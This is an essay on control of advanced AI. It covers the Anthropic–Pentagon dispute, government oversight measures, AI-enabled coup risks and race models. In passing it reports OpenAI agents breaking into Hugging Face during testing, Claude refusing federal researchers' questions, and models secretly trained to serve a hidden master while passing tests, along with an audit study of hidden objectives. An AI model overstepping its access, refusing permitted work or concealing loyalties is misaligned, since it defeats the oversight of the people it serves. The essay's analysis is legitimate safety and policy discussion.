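The statutes' different wording explains the disagreement about intent. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), by the Washington law firm Steptoe, notes that the D.C. Circuit did not dispute Lin's reading of the statute she applied. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent under both statutes.

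The courts disagreed about free speech even though they were considering the same events, so the wording does not explain that disagreement. The D.C. Circuit relied partly on two incidents that suggested Claude might fail the military. Claude had refused to answer some questions from researchers at a federal agency, and Anthropic had raised concerns about a military operation. Lin gave the refusals little weight because the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had fixed the problem. Lin also gave little weight to the concerns about the operation, because Amodei had told the department, before it acted, that he had no objection to it.

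Lin's account of the government's motives is more convincing. Michael's own memo cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown. The department had accepted restrictions like these for two years, and had even given the company a top-secret clearance. The government's best point is that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and the measures came only when it turned down the contract.

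Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government urged them to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the judges will probably agree to a rehearing, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

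In the meantime, the department can order contractors to remove Claude from the work they do for it. Hegseth's wider ban has no legal effect, and JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* reports that the government retreated from it in court. Contractors may still use Claude for other customers.

Anthropic had told Lin that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, but investors still bought its shares when it listed on the stock market in November. The military still relied on its models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker, and the National Security Agency began using Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding weaknesses in software.

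### May a supplier refuse the government?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Voters can punish a president for a badly run war, but they cannot remove Amodei. Joel Thayer (2026) says in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to the Trump administration, that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But he argues that the military cannot plan properly if a supplier it depends on reserves control over lawful uses of its product.

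The best evidence for this view comes from a meeting in December 2025. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the two restrictions. No commander would want to make that call during an attack. If Anthropic were the only company with a capable model, its restrictions could determine how the country fought.

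But Anthropic was not the only supplier. Hegseth said he had many others, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier. A supplier that offers to leave has no veto over what the military does next, although replacing its product in the middle of a war may be slow and costly.

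Anthropic and its supporters see the dispute as the government punishing a company for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's warning that other American firms could be treated the same way if they refuse. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether the D.C. Circuit's reasoning would also apply to a transport company that won't send its staff into a war zone without protection. It might, since the court held that a supplier can be a risk without intending harm.

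The two views conflict less than they appear to. Lin accepted that the department could buy its AI from whomever it liked, and Anthropic did not claim a right to the contract. Hegseth could have fully protected the military's authority just by cancelling the contract. Protecting that authority does not justify telling contractors to end their unrelated business with Anthropic, or explain why the Treasury had to give up Claude.

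The surviving designation is a harder case. Michael argued on CNBC that the department's supply chain consists of weapons developers, who cannot build weapons with a product whose terms forbid it. That is a good reason to keep Claude out of certain contracts, but the department could have written that exclusion into those contracts without declaring an American company a security risk.

Anthropic's refusal also did little to prevent the uses it feared, because a competitor took the work. If Americans don't want the government to use AI for mass surveillance, Congress would have to pass a law against it, which would bind every supplier.

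### Early access, requests and promises

The government has been gentler with companies over the release of new models. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets developers offer officials access to advanced models before public release, under a 30-day process. The government runs classified tests and keeps the results confidential. The Cairo Review calls the arrangement "state access without formal state control", because it is voluntary and the order rejects any licensing system. But executives reportedly now believe officials expect early access and regular consultation, regardless of the order's terms.

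The government also temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, because it believed users could get around the safeguards. Anthropic thought the problem was too limited to justify the restriction. Amazon's cloud business, which knew about the problem because it hosts Anthropic's models, had reportedly alerted officials. Amazon has no general vote at Anthropic, despite its huge shareholding, but its warning may have done more to restrict the model than any shareholder could have.

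OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A request is quicker than a regulation and can address an unforeseen danger, but it gives the public no published reasons to examine and a court little to review. A company that had seen how the government treated Anthropic might not feel free to refuse.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to maintain internal controls, appoint an outside auditor and give a board committee responsibility for safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor could still have influence, because a resignation or critical report would embarrass the company. How much influence depends on what the auditor may see and publish, and on whether the company can dismiss an auditor it dislikes.

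In October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. It has 120 days to produce a report, so the report should appear early in 2027. The Department of Justice has set up its own task force to work with it. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes the department's instructions to its task force, which include advising on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". The task force mainly targets foreign states, criminal groups and fraudsters who misuse AI, so it seems unlikely to put much pressure on developers over safety.

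### What the European Commission can enforce

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document how they build them. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations, the same threshold as in the Sanders bill, need extra care. Their developers must also test for serious risks, reduce them, report accidents and protect the models from theft.

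The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself and order the developer to reduce a risk. If that isn't enough, it can restrict the model or remove it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $40 billion a year, so its maximum fine would be about $1.2 billion, roughly what it lost every ten days that quarter. The company would probably worry more about losing European customers.

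The Commission has more formal power over a release than any American official gained from the June order. But developers don't need its approval to release a model, and it cannot stop them from training one in the United States. A company that objects to the Commission's demands could keep the model out of Europe and sell it elsewhere. The act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military or national security purposes, so it would not have settled Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

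### Which powers do these measures reach?

The five powers of control are the right to profits, the vote and choice of directors, decisions on training and release, legal limits, and the supply of computing power. The measures affect them very unevenly:

| Measure | Powers it touches | Can the government enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties under Biden's order | Legal limits; officials learned about training but could not direct it | Yes, until Trump revoked the order |
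| "All lawful uses" in contracts | Release, but only to the military | Only by refusing to buy |
| Supply chain designation | Legal limits and release, by closing off some customers | Yes, for military contracts |
| June order on early access | Release | No |
| Delay of GPT-5.6 | Release | No, it was a request |
| White House accord | Release, and the board's duties but not the choice of directors | No |
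| Super Intelligence Force | None so far, though its report could lead to legal limits | No |
| Defense Production Act | Release and computing power; perhaps training | Yes, within disputed limits |
| EU AI Act | Legal limits and release in Europe | Yes |
| Takeover | All five | Yes, if Congress passes a law and pays |

Short of a takeover, none of these measures gives the public a share of the profits or lets officials choose a director. That would take an equity stake or a special share. This may not matter much for safety, since a government that can stop a release does not need a seat on the board. The larger gap is in oversight during training, because officials mostly see a model when it is nearly finished. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was still testing them, and a review that begins 30 days before release would come too late to prevent a similar accident.

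The government's strongest unused power is over computing. Every leading developer needs enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. The Defense Production Act lets the president direct computing resources towards national defence, but Congress passed it to speed up production, so a president who used it to slow down AI training would have a much weaker legal case. Congress could make large training runs conditional on safety tests by law, and regulators could enforce this through the companies that own the data centres.

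## Could a small elite take control under any form of ownership?

If Congress let regulators halt large training runs, officials could also decide whose runs went ahead. Stronger public control therefore reduces the danger from company founders but increases the danger from whoever runs the government. Neither group has ever been able to rule alone, because presidents need soldiers and officials, owners need workers, and those people sometimes refuse to cooperate. Advanced AI might one day do most of their work, which would make their refusal matter much less.

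### Refusal as a check on power

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many of the soldiers moved slowly, and some officers ignored orders to drag legislators out. Within hours, 190 members of parliament had voted to end martial law, and the Constitutional Court later removed Yoon from office. In March 1920, a group of officers and right-wing politicians seized Berlin, but civil servants would not take their orders, workers went on strike, and their government lasted less than a week.

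Anyone who plans a coup has to guess how many people will go along with it. That uncertainty probably deters some people from trying, though plenty of coups succeed. A leader with an army of AI-controlled drones, and AI systems to run the ministries, would have far fewer people to persuade. No country has such an army yet, and Anthropic's chief executive told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without human control.

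AI systems can refuse orders too. A developer could train its model to reject any request to help with a coup, and every copy would then refuse together, which soldiers rarely do. But whoever controls the training could also remove the refusal from every copy at once, while a ruler has no comparable way to change the minds of 100,000 reluctant soldiers.

### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) applies the same reasoning to the economy. Governments pay for schools and roads partly because educated, productive citizens make the state rich, and companies pay high salaries because they need skilled staff. This gives ordinary people bargaining power. If AI did the work more cheaply, governments and companies could earn their income without most people and would have less reason to invest in them. Drago and Laine compare this with states that live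 on oil revenue and neglect their citizens. In an earlier version of the essay, Drago wrote that AGI is more like coal or oil than the plough, because only very wealthy organisations can produce it and a few of them will control it.

Governments now depend on their people's work for tax revenue. In 2024 the US government raised more than four-fifths of its revenue from individual income taxes and payroll taxes, most of which fall on wages. If AI companies paid most of the tax instead, a president would have less to lose from a strike or a decline in public health.

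The evidence from oil states is mixed. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that countries that relied on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found that growing oil income did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Oil wealth therefore does not inevitably lead to authoritarian rule, and strong institutions at the start seem to help.

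Oil states are a milder case than AGI, though, because they still need people to teach, police and fight. AGI might replace those people as well. Citizens would keep the vote, which doesn't depend on having a job, but Drago and Laine think citizens can remove their leaders because the leaders can't have an economy or an army without them.

The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) describes an extreme version in which AGI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He sees the closest precedent in what colonialism did to indigenous societies. He calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome, and thinks AI could also bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

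### How AI could help someone seize power

The economic process could take decades. A coup could be much faster. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought examine that danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They worry most about people who already hold high positions, such as heads of state, military commanders and heads of AI companies. Three things could help such a person:

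- Open loyalty. A leader replaces officials or soldiers with AI systems that follow that leader's orders, including illegal ones.
- Secret loyalty. Someone at the developer trains a model to serve a hidden master. The model behaves normally in tests, and an army or ministry then puts it to use.
- Exclusive access. A few people can use an AI system that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking, persuasion or designing weapons.

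A head of state could combine these with legal powers to weaken courts and elections step by step. A commander or hacker could turn military systems against the government. A private group might build its own armed force, though it would first need factories and a way to hide them.

Each form of ownership puts somebody in a good position to try:

| Form of ownership | Who would be best placed | Who could stop them |
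|---|---|---|
| Company controlled by its founders | The founders and a few senior engineers | Government, courts and staff |
| Company under a foundation or trust | The chief executive, if the board defers | The same, and the trustees if they use their powers |
| Company half-owned by a public fund | Executives, or the politicians who choose the fund's commissioners | Courts, the legislature and the other shareholders |
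| State laboratory | The head of government and the laboratory's managers | Courts and the legislature, if they know what the laboratory has built |

Bostrom's proposal to spread the shares more widely would do little about any of these, because a coup depends on who can instruct the system and change its training.

The Forethought researchers therefore want safeguards on the systems themselves. Developers would write rules against helping anyone seize power illegally and train their models to follow them. Company security would prevent any single person, including the chief executive, from secretly changing a model. Outside auditors would check the models for hidden loyalties. Several bodies would have access to the strongest systems, and the armed forces would buy from several suppliers, so that one corrupted model could not control everything.

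Some evidence suggests that auditors can find a model's hidden aims. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed could question the model but had no access to its weights or training data. Auditors would therefore need much more access than an ordinary customer has, and a skilled conspirator might hide a loyalty better than the researchers hid a goal for an exercise.

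All of these safeguards need the consent of powerful people. That may be easier to get now, while no company or politician can be sure of ending up with the best system. A leader who already had the best system would have little reason to agree.

### If only a few dozen people know

Courts and legislatures can't respond to a system they don't know exists. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that developers will probably keep the first AGI hidden for months. He guessed that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after they first had it. He expects a longer delay for AGI, because its owners will fear that disclosure would provoke a public backlash, spur competitors to move faster and lead the government to shut the project down. During the delay, the owners could use the system to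 build better ones, and fewer people would need to know than in earlier secret projects.

A few dozen people would then check whether the AI was safe, and an equally small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. These executives and officials would also decide whether the AI should obey the company or the government if the two disagreed. Kokotajlo thinks they would most likely believe, wrongly, that a dangerous system was under control. If the system really was under control, they would hold unprecedented power over everyone else.

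He expects the White House to be involved even if the company's leaders have bad intentions. An employee who discovered a plot might warn the president. If the company has already told the president that secrecy protects the country from China, the president is more likely to see the employee as a traitor.

The early-access order that Trump signed in June 2026 reduces only part of this danger. Government testers now see some models before release, so a participating company cannot easily surprise the state. But the tests are classified and the results confidential, so citizens and most members of Congress may learn no more than before.

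Kokotajlo used to favour secrecy because he thought openness would intensify the race. He now believes rivals are racing almost as hard as they can anyway. The Manhattan Project hid its work from nearly all of Congress but not from Soviet spies. Kokotajlo would keep model weights secret but make much else public. Companies would report the test scores of their best internal systems and explain why they consider those systems safe. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to the systems, and employees could criticise the safety arguments without asking permission.

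This would let more people spot mistakes, but as he admits, the same small group would still make the decisions. A reader who replied to the essay doubted that even this would help, because the developers would hold the power if they kept the secret, and the president would take it from them if they told him. The reader added that there is no existing procedure for finding out what humanity as a whole wants. That is a good reason not to expect publicity to produce a fair world government, but publicity could still help prevent a coup if enough people learned about the plan in time.

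### Will rival elites check each other?

Even in secret, a company or government would have rivals, and three theories of elites suggest different things about what those rivals would do.

James Madison, later a US president, was the most hopeful. In a *Federalist* essay of 1788, he defended the proposed American constitution by arguing that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". Each branch would have the legal power to block the others, and its officials would have a personal interest in using that power. By analogy, Google would resist a takeover by OpenAI, and both would resist a president who tried to control them.

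A serious weakness of the analogy is that Congress can block a new law or budget by refusing to pass it, while a president who wants an AI system needs only one willing supplier. More competitors can therefore make refusal less effective. Suppose five companies could each build a system for an illegal purpose, and each had an independent 80 percent chance of refusing. If the plan needs all five, the chance that they all agree is 0.2^5, or about 0.03 percent. If it needs only one, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 percent. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours.

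Unlike Madison's branches of government, companies also have no legal right to veto each other's actions, including research, and a company that fears its rivals has a reason to act sooner. Madison meant the branches to compete forever, but the contest between AI developers might end if one gained a large enough lead.

The sociologist Robert Michels was more pessimistic. For *Political Parties* (1911), he studied socialist parties because he reasoned that if even organisations devoted to equality came under the rule of a few, all large organisations would. He found that parties needed full-time leaders, who gained expertise, controlled the party's newspapers and money, and became hard to replace. Most members were too busy or too grateful to challenge them. On his theory, a foundation, a trust or a public AI agency would gradually come under the rule of its managers. OpenAI's deferential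 board fits this theory well, as do Anthropic's trustees, who choose their own successors.

Michels's iron law of oligarchy has exceptions. *Union Democracy* (Lipset, Trow and Coleman, 1956) describes one, the American printers' union, where two organised parties regularly replaced each other in office. A similar opposition in a public AI agency would need its own technical staff and access to the models. Michels's leaders also needed their members' dues and votes, whereas managers who replaced most of their staff with AI would need very little from anyone below them.

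In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain why elites sometimes give power away. Suppose the elite receive a share θ of national income, and a revolution would destroy a share μ of that national income and give the rest to everyone else. Other people have 1 − θ now and would have 1 − μ afterwards, so they gain from a revolution if μ is less than θ. If the elite take 60 percent of income and a revolution would destroy 40 percent, everyone else's income would rise from 40 to 60 percent of the original total.

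The elite can use force or offer money to prevent a revolt. Money may not be enough, because the threat of revolt comes and goes. If people can organise a serious revolt only one year in ten, the elite can stop paying in the other nine. Extending the vote is a more believable promise because it is harder to take back. Acemoglu and Robinson explain Britain's nineteenth-century voting reforms this way.

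AI could increase both the gains and the losses from revolt. If the elite's share of income rose to 90 percent, people would have more to gain from revolt. But if AI systems guarded the elite and ran their factories, a revolt might destroy 95 percent of income, leaving everyone else with 5 percent of the original total instead of 10. People would then be worse off if they revolted, and the elite could use force at little expense, so it would have no reason to share power.

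Modern democracies have already extended the vote, so the book's account of coups is more relevant to them. In that account, the rich overthrow a democracy when they would lose less from a coup than from the taxes it would let them escape. AI could reduce the losses from a coup and make AI fortunes a more tempting target for taxation. If so, it would be safer to pass a measure like the Sanders stock transfer early, while AI companies still depend on staff and courts, than to wait until their owners could resist it.

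The basic model treats the elite as one player, but AI companies and governments don't act as one. A divided elite can be good for citizens, because each side may want their support, but it can also produce temporary alliances that leave citizens out. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) reports that evidence in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI included text messages in which he and Zuckerberg were apparently conspiring against the company, their common competitor.

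### OpenAI as a rival to Google

OpenAI's founders themselves trusted competition to keep one company from controlling advanced AI. On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that there was almost certainly no way to stop humanity from developing AI, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, the year before. Another founder, Greg Brockman, hoped to enter the field "as a neutral group" and make the aim a victory for humanity rather than for one company. Both statements appear in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection on the forum LessWrong of messages made public by OpenAI and through the lawsuit. In 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and complained of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over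 Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016*.

The plan soon became too expensive for a charity. According to OpenAI's timeline, its leaders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for computing. In July 2017, Ilya Sutskever, a founder and its leading scientist, estimated that AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware. Anthropic alone has since promised to spend about 90 times that, mostly on computing. As a nonprofit, OpenAI had raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024). Musk agreed about the scale, writing in one email, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

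Attracting that money meant creating a for-profit company, and somebody had to control it. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports that in a September 2017 email titled "Honest Thoughts", Brockman and Sutskever told Musk the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want such control, but they thought the negotiations had shown how much it mattered to him. They argued that OpenAI existed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", so it should not adopt a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose.

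They were uneasy about Altman too. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes them asking him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also asked how it connected to his political goals. Six years later, Sutskever and other directors dismissed Altman, who returned within days.

In early 2018 Musk proposed taking a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or merging OpenAI into his company Tesla, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The other founders refused, and he left the board. OpenAI set up its for-profit business in 2019 and took money from Microsoft. Musk founded xAI in 2023 and now holds most of the votes at SpaceX, which owns xAI, so he has the kind of control over xAI that the other founders refused him at OpenAI.

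The founders may have helped to prevent the outcome they feared most, since Google does not have the field to itself. But OpenAI became another company in the race they had hoped to make safer, and it now depends on investors as its rivals do. Without OpenAI, Google might have had a monopoly, or it might have moved more slowly with no serious competitor. The emails are a selection, because OpenAI published many of them to defend itself and others came out through Musk's case. They are still good evidence that some of the founders clearly saw the danger of one-person control in 2017, and that this did not help them agree on a lasting alternative.

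### How Musk's lawsuit ended

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of stealing a charity. He wanted OpenAI's 2025 restructuring reversed, Altman removed and $150 billion in damages, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, though SFist puts the damages at $79 billion to $134 billion. On 18 May 2026, nine jurors in Oakland, California, unanimously found after less than two hours of discussion that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims.

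Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. He said he had not understood the full extent of OpenAI's change until 2023, and told the court that suspecting someone might steal your car is different from the theft itself. OpenAI argued that he should have known much earlier, and presented evidence that by 2018 he had accepted that it would probably need a for-profit arm.

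No court has decided whether OpenAI broke its founding promises. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a legal commentary in Chinese, explains that under the verdict form, jurors were to skip that question if they found that the claims were filed too late. The verdict therefore shouldn't be read as approval of the company's conversion. The case also suggests that donors are a weak check on a charity's leaders, since a donor who waits to see how things turn out can lose the right to sue. State attorneys general had more effect by negotiating, and Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* describes the judge as deeply hesitant to undo what they negotiated.

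Other parts of the California case remained open after the verdict. Musk and xAI claim that OpenAI and Microsoft broke competition law by restricting OpenAI's investors from backing rivals and by making exclusive agreements on licences and computing power. In June the judge said she doubted these claims because of the "fierce competition" in AI, but she let both sides argue them further, and in July she appointed a mediator. OpenAI has filed counterclaims accusing Musk and xAI of unfair competition. Musk said he would appeal against the May decision, but to do so before the court settled the remaining claims he needed a separate judgment, which the judge had not issued by August.

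In a second case, in Texas, Musk's companies accuse OpenAI of monopolising chatbots through its agreement with Apple to put ChatGPT on iPhones. OpenAI says the agreement was never exclusive. Apple settled in September on secret terms, and OpenAI's trial is due to begin on 15 March 2027, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026).

The quarrel also affects people outside both companies. After SpaceX bought Cursor, an AI coding company, OpenAI said in August that it would end Cursor's access to its models. Cursor's customers had no say in the decision. OpenAI said it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, given its experience of Musk's companies "violating contracts", according to PYMNTS's *Musk Firms Drop Apple Antitrust Suit but Continue Case Against OpenAI* (2026).

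### Competition, institutions and self-interested warnings

The fierce competition the judge mentions is a good reason to doubt that any one company could seize power. Several developers have similar models, and a breakthrough at one usually reaches the others within months. Both a government's attackers and its defenders could use AI.

Having several developers protects a country better against a company than against its own president, who can order systems from all of them and needs only one to cooperate. A lead of a few months might also matter more if AI systems did most of the research, because the leading developer could use that time to build much better models than its rivals had. Nobody has shown that the lead would grow that fast, but the secrecy Kokotajlo describes would make it hard for outsiders to notice if it did.

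Institutions have also held up fairly well. In 2026 a federal judge blocked the government's wider measures against Anthropic, and voters gave the president's opponents both houses of Congress. AI companies still depend on people who can refuse to cooperate. Technicians maintain their data centres, power companies supply their electricity, and factories in Taiwan make most of their chips, so a group that seized power with today's AI would soon face strikes and shortages. This physical dependence is probably a stronger protection than the courts, whose orders work only if officials carry them out, but it would weaken as robots improved.

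Elites can also use warnings about other elites to seek power for themselves. Musk warned about Google's power and then asked for control of OpenAI. OpenAI's lead lawyer called his lawsuit against the company "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". More recently, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from competition law so that they could slow development together. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration suspects they mainly wanted to keep newcomers out.

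A self-interested warning may still be true, as Musk's worry about one company controlling AGI might have been, so a better test is whether the proposed remedy would also limit the person proposing it. Musk's 2017 terms would have limited Google at most, while Kokotajlo's publication rules would apply to every developer. The exemption is harder to judge, because a slowdown would reduce the companies' sales but also let them settle its terms among themselves. A law that set the same limits for everyone could slow them down without letting them choose the terms.

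## Why would rival AI developers race, and when would they cooperate?

AI companies would not need an exemption from competition law to slow down together if each could safely slow down alone. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains precisely why slowing down alone can be a mistake. Its models are much simpler than the real contest and cannot predict what OpenAI or the Chinese government will do, but they can help identify which conditions would make a race hard to avoid and which would let rivals hold back.

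### The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. The model works like this:

- Each team has a capability, c, which is its skill at building AI. The model assigns capabilities at random between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
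- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's system is safe with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
- A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

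If μ is large, a team gains little by dropping precautions because skill mostly decides the race, but if μ is small, a weak team can win by taking risks.

The model then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own. Suppose there are n teams, none of them knows anyone's capability, and all choose the same s. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth s × e, because the system is safe with probability s and the team prefers its own safe win to a rival's by e. But the team would have won one race in n anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when

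s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table uses their formulas with μ = 1.

| Teams and enmity | Chance of disaster if teams know nobody's capability | If each knows only its own | If each knows everyone's |
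|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer, and so does a higher μ, which means skill matters more. Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With μ = 4 and enmity e = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7 percent with two teams to 4.0 percent with five.

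Surprisingly, the race in the model is more dangerous when teams know about capabilities. When every team's capability is public, the leading team chooses its level of safety according to its lead over the second team, and a narrow lead pushes it to take risks. Teams that know nothing about capabilities cannot react to a close rival. However, the teams in the model choose only once, so they cannot make a promise, check whether a rival has kept one, or respond if it hasn't. Those are the main reasons for wanting openness, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems against Daniel Kokotajlo's proposal that companies publish the test scores of their best internal systems.

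Armstrong and colleagues describe the model as simple and suggest refinements, such as letting the level of enmity vary between teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also simplifies by assuming that a disaster hurts every team equally. A company might expect to survive an accident that ruined a competitor. If it hoped that any accident would be someone else's, it would take more risks than the model predicts.

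### A worked example with two developers

In a smaller example with invented numbers, two developers each choose to be careful or hasty. The winner's system is safe with probability 0.9 if the winner was careful and 0.6 if the winner was hasty. A hasty developer always beats a careful one, and developers who make the same choice are equally likely to win. The values of winning, losing and disaster are the same as in the model above.

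If both developers are careful, each has a 0.45 chance of winning safely and a 0.45 chance of its rival winning safely, so its expected payoff is 0.9(1 − e/2). A developer that turns hasty while its rival stays careful is sure to win, and its expected payoff is 0.6.

| What the two developers do | One developer's payoff | At e = 1 | At e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 0.9(1 − e/2) | 0.45 | 0.675 |
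| It is hasty, its rival careful | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Both are hasty | 0.6(1 − e/2) | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| It is careful, its rival hasty | 0.6(1 − e) | 0 | 0.3 |

Mutual care is stable only if 0.9(1 − e/2) is at least 0.6, so e can be at most 2/3. If e is higher, each developer does better by being hasty whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual care to mutual haste. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after two suspects who each gain by informing on the other, but who get longer sentences if both inform than if both stay silent.

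If e is above 0 but below 2/3, the game is a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can leave to catch a hare alone, and a hunter whose partner leaves gets nothing. Each wants to cooperate if the other will. It is stable for both developers to be careful, but it is also stable for both to be hasty, because a developer that turns careful while its rival stays hasty loses.

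In a stag hunt, whether a developer should be careful depends on how much it trusts its rival to be careful. At an enmity of e = 0.5, it should be careful only if it thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that its rival will be too. At e = 0.2, a 22 percent chance is enough. Reducing enmity can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and reducing it further can lower the trust that cooperation requires.

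The example also explains the claim in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that rivals may race however large the shared catastrophe would be. When a developer knows its rival will be hasty, the chance of disaster is 40 percent whatever the developer does, so its decision depends only on whether it wants a chance of winning. This reasoning fails if one side's restraint lowers the danger, as it would if the other side were far behind.

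### Would owning part of a rival help?

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by merging teams, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims. Exchanging shares is a milder kind of merger. Suppose the owners of each developer care only about money, and hold a share 1 − f of their own project and f of the rival. They receive 1 − f if their own project wins safely and f if the rival does.

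If both developers are careful, each group of owners expects 0.45(1 − f) + 0.45f = 0.45. If one side turns hasty, its owners expect 0.6(1 − f). Mutual care is stable when 0.45 is at least 0.6(1 − f), so f must be at least 1/4. At that minimum, each group owns a quarter of its rival and values the rival's safe win a third as much as its own developer's. This matches the limit of e = 2/3 found above.

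A stake has a weaker effect when only one company owns part of the other. Google owns more than 13 percent of Anthropic and all of its own AI business. On these numbers, its stake in Anthropic would have to reach a third before Google would be willing to stay careful along with Anthropic. Even then, Anthropic's founders would be as eager to win as before. A public fund that held half of every AI company, as Senator Sanders proposes, would have no financial reason to prefer one winner to another, though the private owners of the other half might.

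Investors in ordinary industries already hold shares in competing companies, mostly through index funds. In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated that overlapping shareholders had raised American air fares by 3 to 7 percent. Other economists dispute the estimate. If it is right, common owners can weaken competition even without giving companies orders, and customers pay higher prices as a result. Common ownership of AI companies could make them more careful, but it could also make their products more expensive.

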